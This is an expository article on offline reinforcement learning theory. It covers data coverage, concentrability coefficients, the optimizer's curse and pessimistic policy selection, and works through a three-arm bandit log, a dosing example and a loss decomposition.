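# Pessimism and data coverage in offline learning: when a policy learned from logs is guaranteed to improve on the behaviour that produced them

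## Learning a policy from logged decisions

Offline reinforcement learning chooses a policy, a rule for making decisions, from a fixed log of past decisions and their results. The log might hold a hospital's treatments and their outcomes, or an online shop's recommendations and what its customers then bought. The algorithm cannot try anything new. Most reinforcement learning is online, meaning that the algorithm acts, observes what follows and adjusts, usually in a simulator, where a bad decision does no harm. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that experimenting can have serious consequences when the environment includes patients, students or customers, and that accurate simulators of people are hard to build. Logs avoid both problems because an organisation can collect them without changing how it makes decisions.

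A log contains no data on decisions that nobody took, so an algorithm can learn a policy that appears much better than the old one but performs worse in use. The theory of offline learning concerns which decisions a log must contain, and how an algorithm should treat those that appear rarely, for the learned policy to do at least as well as the policy that produced the log.

### Bandits, decision processes and policies

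The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. A decision-maker picks one of several actions, or arms, and receives a random reward, here between 0 and 1. Each arm has a fixed mean reward that the decision-maker does not know, and choosing an arm does not affect later rewards.

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends the bandit by letting actions affect later states. At each step the decision-maker observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward with mean r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The bandit is the MDP with a single state and γ = 0, as in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021).

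A policy π maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return of one run is the sum of its discounted rewards, and J(π) is the expected return of π from a fixed distribution of starting states. With rewards in [0,1], J(π) lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The goal of reinforcement learning is to choose the optimal policy, π*, which maximises expected total reward (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

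Value functions break J(π) down by situation. V^π(s) is the expected return of π from state s, and Q^π(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Q^π satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q^π(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π takes there. An algorithm that does not know Q^π works with some estimate f. The Bellman error of f at (s,a) is the gap between its two sides, f(s,a) − (r(s,a) + γ E[f(s′,a′)]). Only the true Q^π has zero Bellman error everywhere.

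The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

These shares add up to 1, and J(π) equals the average of r(s,a) under d^π, divided by 1−γ. In a bandit, the occupancy of an arm is the probability of choosing it.

An offline log consists of N records (s, a, r, s′), each giving a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The behaviour policy π_β is the rule that chose the actions, and the data distribution μ gives the frequency of each state-action pair. When π_β alone generated the data, μ is the occupancy of π_β. A new policy will visit state-action pairs in different proportions, a mismatch called distribution shift.

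Small changes in behaviour can greatly shift how much time a policy spends in each state. In an example with two states and γ = 0.9, the behaviour policy starts in state 1 and at each step has a 1 percent chance of moving permanently to state 2. It spends about 8 percent of its discounted time in state 2. A new policy that moves at the first opportunity spends 90 percent of its discounted time there, so the log has the least data on the state the new policy visits most.

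An identity that Jiang and Xie use throughout their survey makes the damage precise. If J_f(π) is the return that an estimate f predicts for π, then

J_f(π) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × (average Bellman error of f under d^π).

The algorithm can measure Bellman error only on the logged data, which have distribution μ. A value estimate may fit these data almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a policy that reaches states and actions the log rarely or never contains. Concentrability coefficients measure how far the policy's distribution over states and actions can differ from μ.

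### A log with three arms

A bandit log with 1,000 records is enough to show the main difficulty.

| Arm | Pulls | Share of the log (μ) | Mean reward in the log | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.900 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 98 | 0.098 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 2 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The logged means of A and B equal the true means, by assumption, so the only error is in C, where both pulls happened to pay the full reward. The behaviour policy chooses the arms in the proportions of the log. Its value is

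J(π_β) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.098 × 0.7 + 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.609.

An algorithm that chooses the arm with the highest estimate compares 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, picks C, and earns 0.2. This is about a third of what the policy it replaces earns, even though the log contains 98 accurate records of the best arm.

A misleading record like C's becomes likely when the log covers many such arms. If C's reward is either 0 or 1, the probability that both pulls return 1 is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. But if the log held fifty arms like C, each pulled twice, the chance that at least one returned 1 both times would be about 87 percent. Problems with many states have far more than fifty candidate policies.

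### Why the winning estimate tends to be too high

The largest of several estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, because choosing the largest selects for upward error as well as for high true value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis. Murphy treats it in reinforcement learning as maximization bias. The expected maximum of several estimates is at least the maximum of their expectations, E[max X] ≥ max E[X].

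The effect is larger when the options' true values are closer together. In a simulation with three options, the chosen option fell short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations when all three were equally good, 0.54 when their true values were one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they were three standard deviations apart (corrected figures from Smith and Winkler, 2007, *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse").

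*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, distinguishes an inflated estimate from a bad choice. In the three-arm log, the estimate for C exceeds its true mean by 0.8, while the regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best arm, is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. When all three arms are equally good, the winner's estimate is still inflated, but the regret is zero.

*Valuing Winners* argues that picking the highest estimate should keep regret low in an experiment, since the rule uses all the data to find the winner. That seems right when the groups are of similar size. With 333 pulls of each arm, C's estimate would have a standard error of about 0.02 and practically no chance of exceeding 0.7. Logs are rarely so balanced, because whoever made the decisions was trying to choose well, and the arms they avoided have the noisiest estimates.

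Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that this failure can occur even in very favourable logs, where the best arm makes up at least 1/1.1 (about 91 percent) of the data. For any log size of at least 500 and any target loss below 0.3, there is such a bandit on which the highest-estimate rule loses at least the target amount in expectation. More data therefore does not prevent the failure in the worst case, because for each of these log sizes there is some bandit on which the rule fails.

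Why should one bad estimate matter so much when the good arm is so well known? Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, answer with a general bound. Let f(x) be the true value of option x, f̂(x) its estimate, x* the truly best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of {[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]} + max over x of {f̂(x) − f(x)}.

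The minimum is small if at least one reasonably good option is not badly underestimated. The maximum is small only if no option is badly overestimated. A single large overestimate can therefore lead to a bad choice, even though underestimates do harm only when they affect all the good options. In the three-arm log, the largest overestimate is C's 0.8. C also gives the minimum, 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the bound is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, which equals the regret. If both pulls of C had returned a reward of 0, its estimate would have been 0.2 too low, and the rule would have picked B with no regret.

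Buckman and colleagues also argue that practice tends to resemble the worst case. In most real tasks, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and a log contains little information about most of them. Some of these poorly known policies will get inflated estimates, so the policy with the highest estimate will probably be bad. They do not prove this claim about typical problems, but they point to the overestimation that researchers have widely observed in deep reinforcement learning.

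In an MDP the error also spreads. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state using the highest estimated value among the actions available at the next state. If that estimate is too high by chance, it raises the estimates of every state that leads there. An online learner would visit the overestimated state, receive less reward than expected and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't collect the data to do this.

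Nor can one simply trust a model's own forecast of how well the chosen policy will do. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, built a simulation of refugee placement in which no assignment policy could beat random assignment. The usual method, which fits a predictive model and uses it to score the new policy, reported employment gains of around 60 percent. Published estimates for the real problem run from 22 to 75 percent. (One of the teams behind those estimates has since established gains with a method that does not rely on such a model.)

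Bastani and colleagues show that large false gains can appear even when the model is accurate on held-out data, the historical assignments were random, and one half of the data is used to choose the policy and the other to score it. In the three-arm log the whole problem is noise, but here systematic error also matters. Fitting methods that guard against noise pull estimates towards zero where data are scarce, and the resulting error can favour the new policy in both halves.

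### Near-optimal, best covered, or better than before

Papers on offline learning promise different things under similar words, and three goals in particular are easy to confuse.

A near-optimality guarantee compares the learned policy π̂ with π*. In the usual form, J(π̂) is within ε of J(π*) with probability at least 1−δ. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) calls this form (ε,δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Other results, including several by Rashidinejad and colleagues, instead bound the average of J(π*) − J(π̂) over random logs.

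A more modest goal is to match the best policy that the log covers, meaning the best one whose decisions appear often enough for us to estimate its reward. The guarantee then compares π̂ with this comparison policy, which may be far from optimal.

The remaining goal is to improve on the behaviour policy. Steier gives the example of a policy learned from hospital records, which nobody should deploy without certifying, at a stated confidence, that it improves on the status quo. The standard formalization, safe policy improvement, requires J(π̂) ≥ J(π_β) − ζ with probability at least 1−δ, so despite its name it allows a small loss of up to ζ.

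In the three-arm log, always choosing B meets all three goals. Always choosing A earns 0.6, which is within 0.1 of the optimum. Many would accept that as near-optimal, but it is slightly worse than the behaviour policy's 0.609. A policy within ε of the optimum is guaranteed to improve on the behaviour policy only when the behaviour policy is more than ε below the optimum.

The goals also differ if C's true mean is 0.9 instead of 0.2. That bandit could easily have produced the same log, since two pulls of C would then both give a reward with probability 81 percent. Always choosing B would still match the best well-covered arm and beat the behaviour policy, now worth about 0.610, but it would fall 0.2 short of optimal. No algorithm can tell the two bandits apart with any confidence from two pulls, so a guarantee of near-optimality requires an assumption about how often the log contains the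 optimal arm.

Improvement has one practical advantage over the other goals because its benchmark is easy to measure. The behaviour policy generated the log, so the average logged reward estimates that policy's value without any distribution shift. In the three-arm log, this average is 0.6106, close to the true value of 0.609.

### What the guarantees assume about the log

The standard analysis treats the N records as independent draws, with each pair (s,a) drawn from μ and the reward and next state generated by the environment. The counts 900, 98 and 2 are one outcome of such a draw. Jiang and Xie call independence a standard simplification, since real logs usually consist of runs in which each step leads to the next, so neighbouring records depend on each other. Independence also fails when the logging system learns while it collects data. For example, if the system drops an arm after a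 few bad results, the estimate of that arm's value is too low on average.

States must also be Markov, meaning that the recorded state and action contain everything that bears on the reward and the next state. If a patient's response depends on last month's dose and the state omits it, the Bellman equation no longer holds for the recorded states. Treating the whole history as the state fixes this, but Jiang and Xie note that the log must then cover entire histories, which is a far stronger requirement.

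The third assumption is that nothing outside the log influenced both the logged action and its result. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes how an influence of this kind, called an unmeasured confounder, creates a misleading association between actions and rewards. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a physician who sets doses according to a patient's sensitivity to the drug when the data do not record that sensitivity.

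Suppose the arms in the three-arm log are treatments, leaving C aside. A succeeds with probability 0.6 for everyone, while B succeeds with probability 0.7 in mild cases and 0.3 in severe ones. Half of all patients are mild cases, and physicians gave B only to them, without recording severity. The log therefore shows a success rate of 0.7 for B, and more records of the same kind wouldn't change that. Giving B to everyone would succeed at a rate of only 0.5, well below the 0.609 that the physicians achieved. The log still measures the physicians' own performance correctly, but it is misleading about what would happen if someone else chose the treatments.

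Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* that standard methods can produce harmful policies when unrecorded factors affect both the logged decisions and their outcomes. They replace the usual value estimate with a bound that allows for these factors. Randomising the logged decisions with known probabilities prevents this confounding. Without randomisation, assuming that there is no such confounding is a matter of judgement. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) states that offline data cannot verify this assumption and that practical settings often violate it.

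## What it means for data to cover a policy

The three-arm log has enough data to estimate the value of the policy "always choose A" accurately, but far too little to do the same for "always choose C". The concentrability coefficient measures this difference, both for bandits and for problems with many states.

### The concentrability coefficient

For a policy π and a data distribution μ, the coefficient is the largest ratio between the time π spends on a state-action pair and that pair's share of the log:

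C^π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a).

A pair counts as 0 if the policy never visits it and the log doesn't contain it. The coefficient is infinite if the policy visits any pair that is missing from the log.

C^π is never below 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the optimal policy, and the same argument works for any policy: d^π and μ each add up to 1, so d^π must be at least as large as μ at some pair. The coefficient equals 1 exactly when the two distributions are identical. If a single behaviour policy generated the whole log, its coefficient is therefore 1.

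If C^π = 10, for example, every pair's share of the log is at least a tenth of its share under π. A log of N records then contains, on average, at least as many records of each pair as N/10 draws from π would.

In a bandit, as Rashidinejad and colleagues note, the coefficient for always choosing arm a is 1/μ(a). The three-arm log gives these values:

| Policy | C^π |
|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 1 |
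| Always A | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.5/0.098 ≈ 5.1 |
| Always B | 1/0.098 ≈ 10.2 |
| Always C | 1/0.002 = 500 |

In problems with several states, the coefficient also depends on which states the policy's actions lead to. In the earlier two-state example, let "move" be the action that leaves state 1. The behaviour policy spends about 0.92 percent of its discounted time taking "move" in state 1 and 8.3 percent in state 2. The new policy, which moves at once, spends 10 percent and 90 percent. Each of the new policy's shares is about 10.9 times the behaviour policy's, so C^π is about 10.9, even though the new policy is a hundred times as likely to choose "move" in state 1.

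### One policy or all of them

Single-policy concentrability is the condition that C^π is finite for one comparison policy, usually the optimal one, whose coefficient is C*. All-policy concentrability is the condition that C^π stays below some bound for every candidate policy at once. In the three-arm log, C* is 10.2 because B is the best arm, while the all-policy coefficient is 500 because of C. (Two-policy concentrability lies in between and adds the optimal policy of a regularised problem to the policies that the log must cover.)

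Most of the earlier theory assumed all-policy coverage. Rashidinejad and colleagues list several even stronger conditions. Some papers bound the ratio separately at every time step, which is more demanding because a policy may concentrate on one pair at a single step. In the two-state example, the new policy always chooses "move" at the first step, and this pair makes up only 0.92 percent of the log, so the ratio at that step is 109 instead of 10.9.

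Another common assumption is that every state-action pair makes up at least some minimum share μ_min of the log, so every policy's coefficient is at most 1/μ_min. This requires data on every action, including those that good policies never take. If an expert who always acts optimally produced the log, C* is 1, but the log may contain no data on the actions the expert avoided, which makes μ_min 0. Such a log is ideal for learning to match the expert, even though it can't be used to evaluate the alternatives.

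### Covering pairs or covering whole runs

C^π compares how often state-action pairs occur under π and in the logs. Importance sampling, an older approach, does the same for entire runs and needs far more data when runs are long.

Importance sampling estimates J(π) by reweighting logged runs. Suppose a run has H steps with states s_0, …, s_{H−1} and actions a_0, …, a_{H−1}. The estimator multiplies the run's return by

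w = [π(a_0|s_0)/π_β(a_0|s_0)] × … × [π(a_{H−1}|s_{H−1})/π_β(a_{H−1}|s_{H−1})],

and averages the results over all runs. The weight w is the probability of the run's actions under π divided by their probability under π_β. Runs that π would produce more often count for more, and the average is an unbiased estimate of J(π) as long as π_β sometimes takes every action that π takes.

The trouble is the size of the weights. If no single ratio exceeds C_A, then w can be as large as C_A^H. Jiang and Xie give the resulting error bound for n logged runs: up to a constant factor, and with probability at least 1−δ,

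error ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × √(C_A^H × log(1/δ) / n).

The number of runs needed for a given accuracy therefore grows exponentially with the horizon H. This growth is called the curse of horizon, and a problem with one state and two actions illustrates it.

Suppose each run of that problem lasts 20 steps, and the behaviour policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability at each step. We want to evaluate the policy that always takes action 1. Each action makes up half of the log, so the state-action ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. The behaviour policy takes action 1 at all 20 steps with probability 1/2^20, so the ratio for whole runs is 2^20, or 1,048,576.

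Suppose the log holds 10,000 runs. It then contains about 100,000 records of action 1, which is plenty for estimating that action's mean reward. But the probability that at least one run consists entirely of action 1 is only about 1 percent. If none does, every weight is zero, and importance sampling estimates the policy's value as zero. If one does, the estimate is about 105 times that run's return.

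The problem is easy because all 2^20 action sequences pass through the same state, so an algorithm can pool the records from every step. Importance sampling does not use this shared structure. Refinements such as normalising the weights or combining them with a value estimate reduce the error, but Jiang and Xie say the sample requirements are still of the same general kind.

Importance sampling still works well when the horizon is one step or the new policy is very close to π_β. In contextual bandits, which have a one-step horizon, the decision-maker sees a state, acts once and collects a reward. Companies use importance sampling for these problems and often add a little random exploration so that no ratio becomes too large. With a longer horizon, the weights stay small only if the policies are very close. If the new policy chooses action 1 with probability 52.5 percent instead of 50, C_A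 is 1.05 and the largest weight over 20 steps is 1.05^20, or about 2.7. At 60 percent, the largest weight is about 38.

Unlike methods based on state-action coverage, it also remains valid when the recorded state omits something important, because it does not require two visits to the same recorded state to be alike.

### When no log can cover every policy

Records from different histories cannot be pooled if no two histories lead to the same state. An example is a tree where the decision-maker starts at the root and chooses left or right 20 times, with each choice leading to a new state. There are 2^20 possible final state-action pairs, and a deterministic policy reaches exactly one of them. Each final pair belongs to a single run, so covering pairs is as hard as covering whole runs.

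Could a carefully designed log cover every policy in the tree? Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the smallest all-policy coefficient that any log could achieve, even one designed with full knowledge of the environment. They work with a fixed number of steps and compare the policy with the log at each step separately, without discounting. For a given step, coverability equals

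sum over (s,a) of the highest probability with which any policy reaches (s,a).

The overall figure is the largest of these sums across steps. To see why the sum is a lower limit, suppose a log achieves coefficient C for all policies. Each pair's share of the log must then be at least 1/C times the highest probability that any policy reaches that pair. The shares add up to 1, so C must be at least the sum of these highest probabilities. A log whose shares are proportional to them achieves this value exactly.

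In the three-arm bandit the sum is 3, so a log with equal numbers of pulls would lower the all-policy coefficient from 500 to 3. In the one-state problem the sum is 2, which the random log already achieves. In the tree, some policy reaches each of the 2^20 final pairs with certainty, so the sum is 2^20. No log can do better, and even a million runs would contain fewer than one record per final pair on average. (The discounted coefficient C^π gives less weight to late steps. With γ = 0.9 its smallest possible all-policy value is about 32,000, which is still hopeless for most purposes.)

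If every run in the log follows the same path, the coefficient for that path is 1. Xie and colleagues point out that a log with a coefficient of 1 exists for the optimal policy in any problem, since one can collect the data with that policy. The existence of a log with good single-policy coverage therefore doesn't indicate how hard the problem is to explore.

Real logs usually contain some variation, but it adds only limited coverage. Suppose the behaviour policy goes left with probability 95 percent at every step of the tree. At the final step, the policy that always goes left has a coefficient of 1/0.95^20, or about 2.8. A policy that goes right once and left otherwise has a coefficient of 53, and one that goes right twice has a coefficient of about 1,000. The policy that always goes right has a coefficient of 20^20, or roughly 10^26. The log therefore covers only the behaviour policy's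 usual path and small departures from it.

The tree is an extreme case, and all-policy coverage can be possible even when there are many states. Jiang and Xie discuss low-rank MDPs, in which P(s′|s,a) is the inner product of a k-dimensional vector for (s,a) and another for s′. The state distributions of all policies are then combinations of the same k functions, and some log achieves an all-policy coefficient of at most k times the number of actions. Xie and colleagues give a related example in which the recorded states are screen images from a video game and a small hidden game state determines what happens next. Coverability then depends on the number of hidden states, not the number of images. But these results only show that a good log exists, and there is no particular reason to expect an organisation to produce one by logging its ordinary decisions.

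### Averaging the ratio

C^π depends on the single worst pair, which makes it a crude measure. To see where it gives too much away, we can follow how it enters an error bound. Let e_f(s,a) be the Bellman error of a value estimate f under the policy π. The identity given earlier states that the error in the predicted return is the average of e_f under d^π, divided by 1−γ. This average is at most the root mean square of e_f under d^π. Replacing d^π by μ then increases the mean square by a factor of at most C^π. Hence

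|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × √(C^π × E_μ[e_f²]).

The coefficient bounds how many times larger errors under the new policy can be than errors on the log. The finer measures mostly come from tightening this bound.

The first of them replaces the largest ratio by its second moment:

E_μ[(d^π/μ)²] = sum over (s,a) of d^π(s,a)² / μ(s,a).

This is also the average of d^π/μ over the pairs that π visits, so it can't exceed the maximum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can replace C^π in the bound above, with no assumption about the value function.

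Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how large the gain can be. They take two arms, with μ(a2) = ε² and π(a2) = ε. The ratio for a2 is 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, while the second moment stays below 2. At ε = 0.01, the largest ratio is 100 and the second moment is 0.99²/0.9999 + 0.01²/0.0001 ≈ 1.98. (Their own coefficient is the square root of the second moment, about 1.41 here.)

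With 1,000 records, this log would probably contain no pulls of a2. The second moment is still small because π chooses a2 only 1 percent of the time, so even a completely wrong estimate for a2 changes the policy's estimated value by at most 0.01. The measure therefore relies on the policy rarely choosing actions that have little data in the log. It gives no improvement for a deterministic policy in a bandit, which puts all its weight on one arm. For "always B" in the three-arm log, both measures are 10.2.

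The second moment is still infinite if π ever visits a pair with μ = 0. To handle this, Rashidinejad and colleagues mention requiring a bounded ratio only on a subset of pairs and accounting separately for the small share of time, ξ, that π spends outside that subset.

### Clipping the ratio

Averaging makes rarely visited pairs matter less. The coefficient of Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead relaxes the requirement for pairs that the policy visits very often. With S states, the clipped coefficient is

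max over (s,a) of min{d*(s,a), 1/S} / μ(s,a),

where d* is the occupancy of the optimal policy. Once a pair takes up more than 1/S of the policy's time, any further time spent there no longer raises the requirement on the log.

Suppose there are 1,000 states with two actions each, and the log covers all 2,000 state-action pairs equally. Suppose also that the optimal policy spends 90 percent of its time in one state and divides the rest evenly among the others. C* is then 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800, but the clipped coefficient is 0.001 × 2,000 = 2. The second moment is about 1,620, so averaging reduces the coefficient only slightly in this example.

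A rough calculation for γ = 0 suggests why it is safe to ignore so much of the policy's time. Let S be the number of states, μ(s) the share of the log in which the optimal policy's action appears in state s, and d(s) the share of time the policy spends there. State s contributes about d(s)/√(Nμ(s)) to the error. If C* = C, then μ(s) is at least d(s)/C, and the contributions add up to at most √(SC/N). If instead we know only that each μ(s) is at least 1/(SC), every contribution is at most d(s) × √(SC/N). Since the d(s) add up to 1, the total has the same limit. More data on the busiest state would therefore improve the estimate for that state but not the order of the overall bound.

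The clipped coefficient relies on a finite number of states and on bounds that already grow with S. Li and colleagues prove that their sample-size bounds hold with either C* or the clipped coefficient. The clipped coefficient is never larger than C* and can be as low as 1/S, whereas C* is at least 1. Chen and colleagues say that clipping helps most when the log is close to uniform. In a bandit, clipping changes nothing because S = 1 and no occupancy exceeds 1. The clipped coefficient was originally defined for the optimal policy, but *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it to any deterministic comparison policy.

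### Using the structure of the value functions

The measures so far treat each pair as a separate unknown, so data on one pair carry no information about another. This is too pessimistic in large problems, where an algorithm chooses its value estimate f from a class of functions F, such as linear functions of a few recorded variables. A function in F that fits well on some pairs may have to fit well on others too.

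This suggests comparing errors directly instead of comparing visits. The Bellman-error ratio is

C_sq = max over f in F of E_{d^π}[e_f²] / E_μ[e_f²].

The coverage coefficient is small when every function in F with small errors on the log also has small errors under π. The log may miss a state-action pair entirely, provided that any function in F that is wrong about this pair is also noticeably wrong about pairs in the log.

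Jiang and Xie also describe a tighter version:

C_avg = max over f in F of (E_{d^π}[e_f])² / E_μ[e_f²].

The numerator now squares the average error instead of averaging the squares, so positive and negative errors under π can cancel. This matches the identity for the return, which involves only the average error.

Both ratios have simple forms when the Bellman errors are linear in a vector of features φ(s,a). (In problems with more than one step, Bellman completeness guarantees this for a linear class.) Let Σ_μ be the average of φφᵀ over the log and Σ_π the same average under the policy. These matrices are often called covariance matrices, although nobody has subtracted the means. Then

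C_sq ≤ max over vectors u of (uᵀ Σ_π u) / (uᵀ Σ_μ u),

C_avg ≤ m_πᵀ Σ_μ⁻¹ m_π, where m_π is the average of φ under π.

The first bound is finite only if the log varies in every feature direction that the policy uses. The second requires the log to cover only the direction of the policy's mean feature vector.

A one-step dosing problem shows the difference. Let x be the dose relative to the usual one, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and assume that the mean reward is linear in x, so the features are φ = (1, x). Physicians have varied the dose only slightly, with x = −0.1 in half of the log and x = 0.1 in the other half. The matrix Σ_μ then has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

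The first example is the policy that always gives x = 1. This dose never occurs in the log, so C^π and the second moment are both infinite. Both linear bounds equal 1 + 1/0.01 = 101. We can estimate the slope of the line from the log, but at ten times the logged range, any error in the slope causes a prediction error ten times as large and a squared error a hundred times as large.

For a policy that gives x = 1 or x = −1 with equal probability, the bound based on covariance matrices is 100. The bound based on the average feature, (1, 0), is only 1, because an error in the slope raises the estimate for one dose and lowers the estimate for the other by the same amount. The policy's average value is easy to estimate, even though the estimate for either dose alone may be far off. Jiang and Xie make the general point that coverage in the sense of C_avg ensures an accurate J(π), but that learning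 a function that is accurate across individual states and actions requires the stronger coverage that C_sq measures.

These gains depend entirely on the assumed form of the function. If the true response to the dose bends downward beyond x = 0.5, the log contains no sign of it, and an estimate with a coefficient of 101 is wrong.

A related assumption bounds the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_μ away from zero, so the log must vary by some minimum amount in every feature direction. If the squared length of φ is at most L, both linear coefficients are at most L divided by that eigenvalue, for every policy. In the dosing problem this bound is 2/0.01 = 200. When each pair has its own indicator feature, the smallest eigenvalue is the smallest share μ(s,a), and the assumption reduces to the earlier, demanding condition that the log contain every pair.

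### How the measures compare

For any policy, C_sq and the second moment are both at least C_avg and at most C^π. Either can be larger, because C_sq uses the structure of F and the second moment uses the policy's pattern of visits. The clipped coefficient is also at most C^π, but it can be larger or smaller than the second moment.

The table gives the measures for four examples. In the first three, F contains all functions. The second example replaces the two arms of the ε example with two states that are visited in the same proportions and have one action each. In the dosing example, the entries for C_sq and C_avg are the linear bounds.

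| Example | C^π | Second moment | Clipped | C_sq | C_avg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B, three-arm log | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Two states, ε = 0.01 | 100 | 1.98 | 100 | 100 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 states, uniform log | 1,800 | 1,620 | 2 | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| Doses of 1 and −1 | infinite | infinite | not defined | 100 | 1 |

When F contains all functions, C_sq equals C^π and C_avg equals the second moment. Zhu and colleagues prove the first equality. If for every state-action pair F contains a function whose Bellman error is nonzero only at that pair, then the maximum over F includes the ratio d^π/μ at every pair. Jiang and Xie give the second moment as the limit of both measures, but this is correct only for C_avg. The limit matters for large neural networks because, as the function class becomes more flexible, an accurate fit on the log implies less about anything outside it,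 and C_sq gets closer to C^π.

### Why C^π is usually unknown

In a bandit, C^π can be estimated by counting how often each arm appears in the log. C* is harder to estimate, even here, because it depends on which arm is best. For the three-arm log, C* is 10.2 if B is best and 500 if C is best, and two pulls of C are too few to tell which.

With more than one state, C^π usually cannot be determined from the log, even for a fully specified policy. The occupancy d^π depends on where the policy's actions lead, which can be learned from the log only for actions that appear in it often enough. Jiang and Xie call the coefficient "generally inaccessible" for this reason.

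For example, suppose a policy takes action b in the starting state and then stays wherever it ends up, with γ = 0.9. The log has 1,000 records, and b appears in two of them, both times leading to state X. X makes up a tenth of the log, and another state, Y, accounts for a single record. These shares serve as μ. If b always leads to X, the largest ratio is the one for b, 0.1/0.002 = 50. But if b leads to Y 30 percent of the time, the policy spends 27 percent of its discounted time in Y, and C^π is 0.27/0.001 = 270. In that case, there would still be a 49 percent chance that both records of b show X, so poor coverage also makes it hard to tell from the log how poor the coverage is.

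We can still find or bound some coefficients without knowing the dynamics. The behaviour policy has a coefficient of 1 if it alone generated the log. In the linear case, Σ_μ depends only on the log, so we can estimate its smallest eigenvalue directly and use it to bound the coefficient for all policies, if the linear form is right.

Known action probabilities give another bound on C^π. If π is never more than C_A times as likely as π_β to take any action, then in a problem with H steps, any run is at most C_A^H times as likely under π as under π_β. The same limit applies to the probability of visiting any state-action pair, so C^π is at most C_A^H, whatever the dynamics. In the one-state problem, the policy that takes action 1 with probability 52.5 percent has a bound of 2.7 and a true value of 1.05. For the policy that always takes action 1, the bound is 1,048,576 and the true value is 2.

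## Why pessimism needs only the comparison policy covered

The rule that picks the highest estimate fails on the three-arm log because of arm C, which no good policy would use. Any guarantee for that rule must therefore assume good data even on bad arms. A pessimistic learner instead chooses the policy with the best lower bound on its value, and its guarantee requires good data only on the comparison policy. We can see why by splitting the loss into three parts and working out what data each part requires.

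### Three parts of the loss

Let π̂ be the learned policy, π′ the comparison policy and f any estimate of the value function. Write f(s,π) for the average of f(s,a) over the actions that π takes in state s, and let e_f be the Bellman error of f under π̂. Jiang and Xie give the following equation, which they call the generalised performance-difference lemma:

J(π′) − J(π̂) = (1/(1−γ)) × (advantage + underestimation + overestimation), where

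- advantage is the average of f(s,π′) − f(s,π̂) over the states that π′ visits;
- underestimation is the average of −e_f under d^π′;
- overestimation is the average of e_f under d^π̂.

The equation is exact for every f and every pair of policies. To derive it, add and subtract J_f(π̂), the return that f predicts for the learned policy:

J(π′) − J(π̂) = [J(π′) − J_f(π̂)] + [J_f(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is the overestimation term divided by 1−γ, by the identity that links prediction error to Bellman error. Along a run of π′, the discounted sum of the differences f(s_t,π̂) − γf(s_{t+1},π̂) is f(s_0,π̂), whose average is J_f(π̂). The first bracket is therefore the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + γf(s′,π̂) − f(s,π̂) along the run. Adding and subtracting f(s,a) splits each summand into −e_f(s,a), which gives the underestimation term, and f(s,a) − f(s,π̂), which gives the advantage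 term.

In the three-arm log, suppose the comparison policy is "always B" and the learned policy is "always C". The estimated advantage of B over C is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3, the underestimation of B is 0, and the overestimation of C is 0.8. These three terms add up to the regret of 0.5.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove the same decomposition for problems with a fixed number of steps. They call the overestimation term "spurious correlation", because the same log determines both the errors and the learned policy. This is the selection effect behind the optimizer's curse. The underestimation term is free of this effect because the comparison policy doesn't depend on the log, and in a bandit with unbiased estimates the term averages to zero.

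### Why a greedy learner needs both policies covered

A greedy learner takes the action with the highest f(s,a) in every state. By its own estimate, no other policy does better anywhere, so the advantage term is at most zero. The other two terms remain. Bounding each by the Bellman error on the log, as in the earlier bound for a single policy, gives

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × (√C^π′ + √C^π̂) × √(E_μ[e_f²]).

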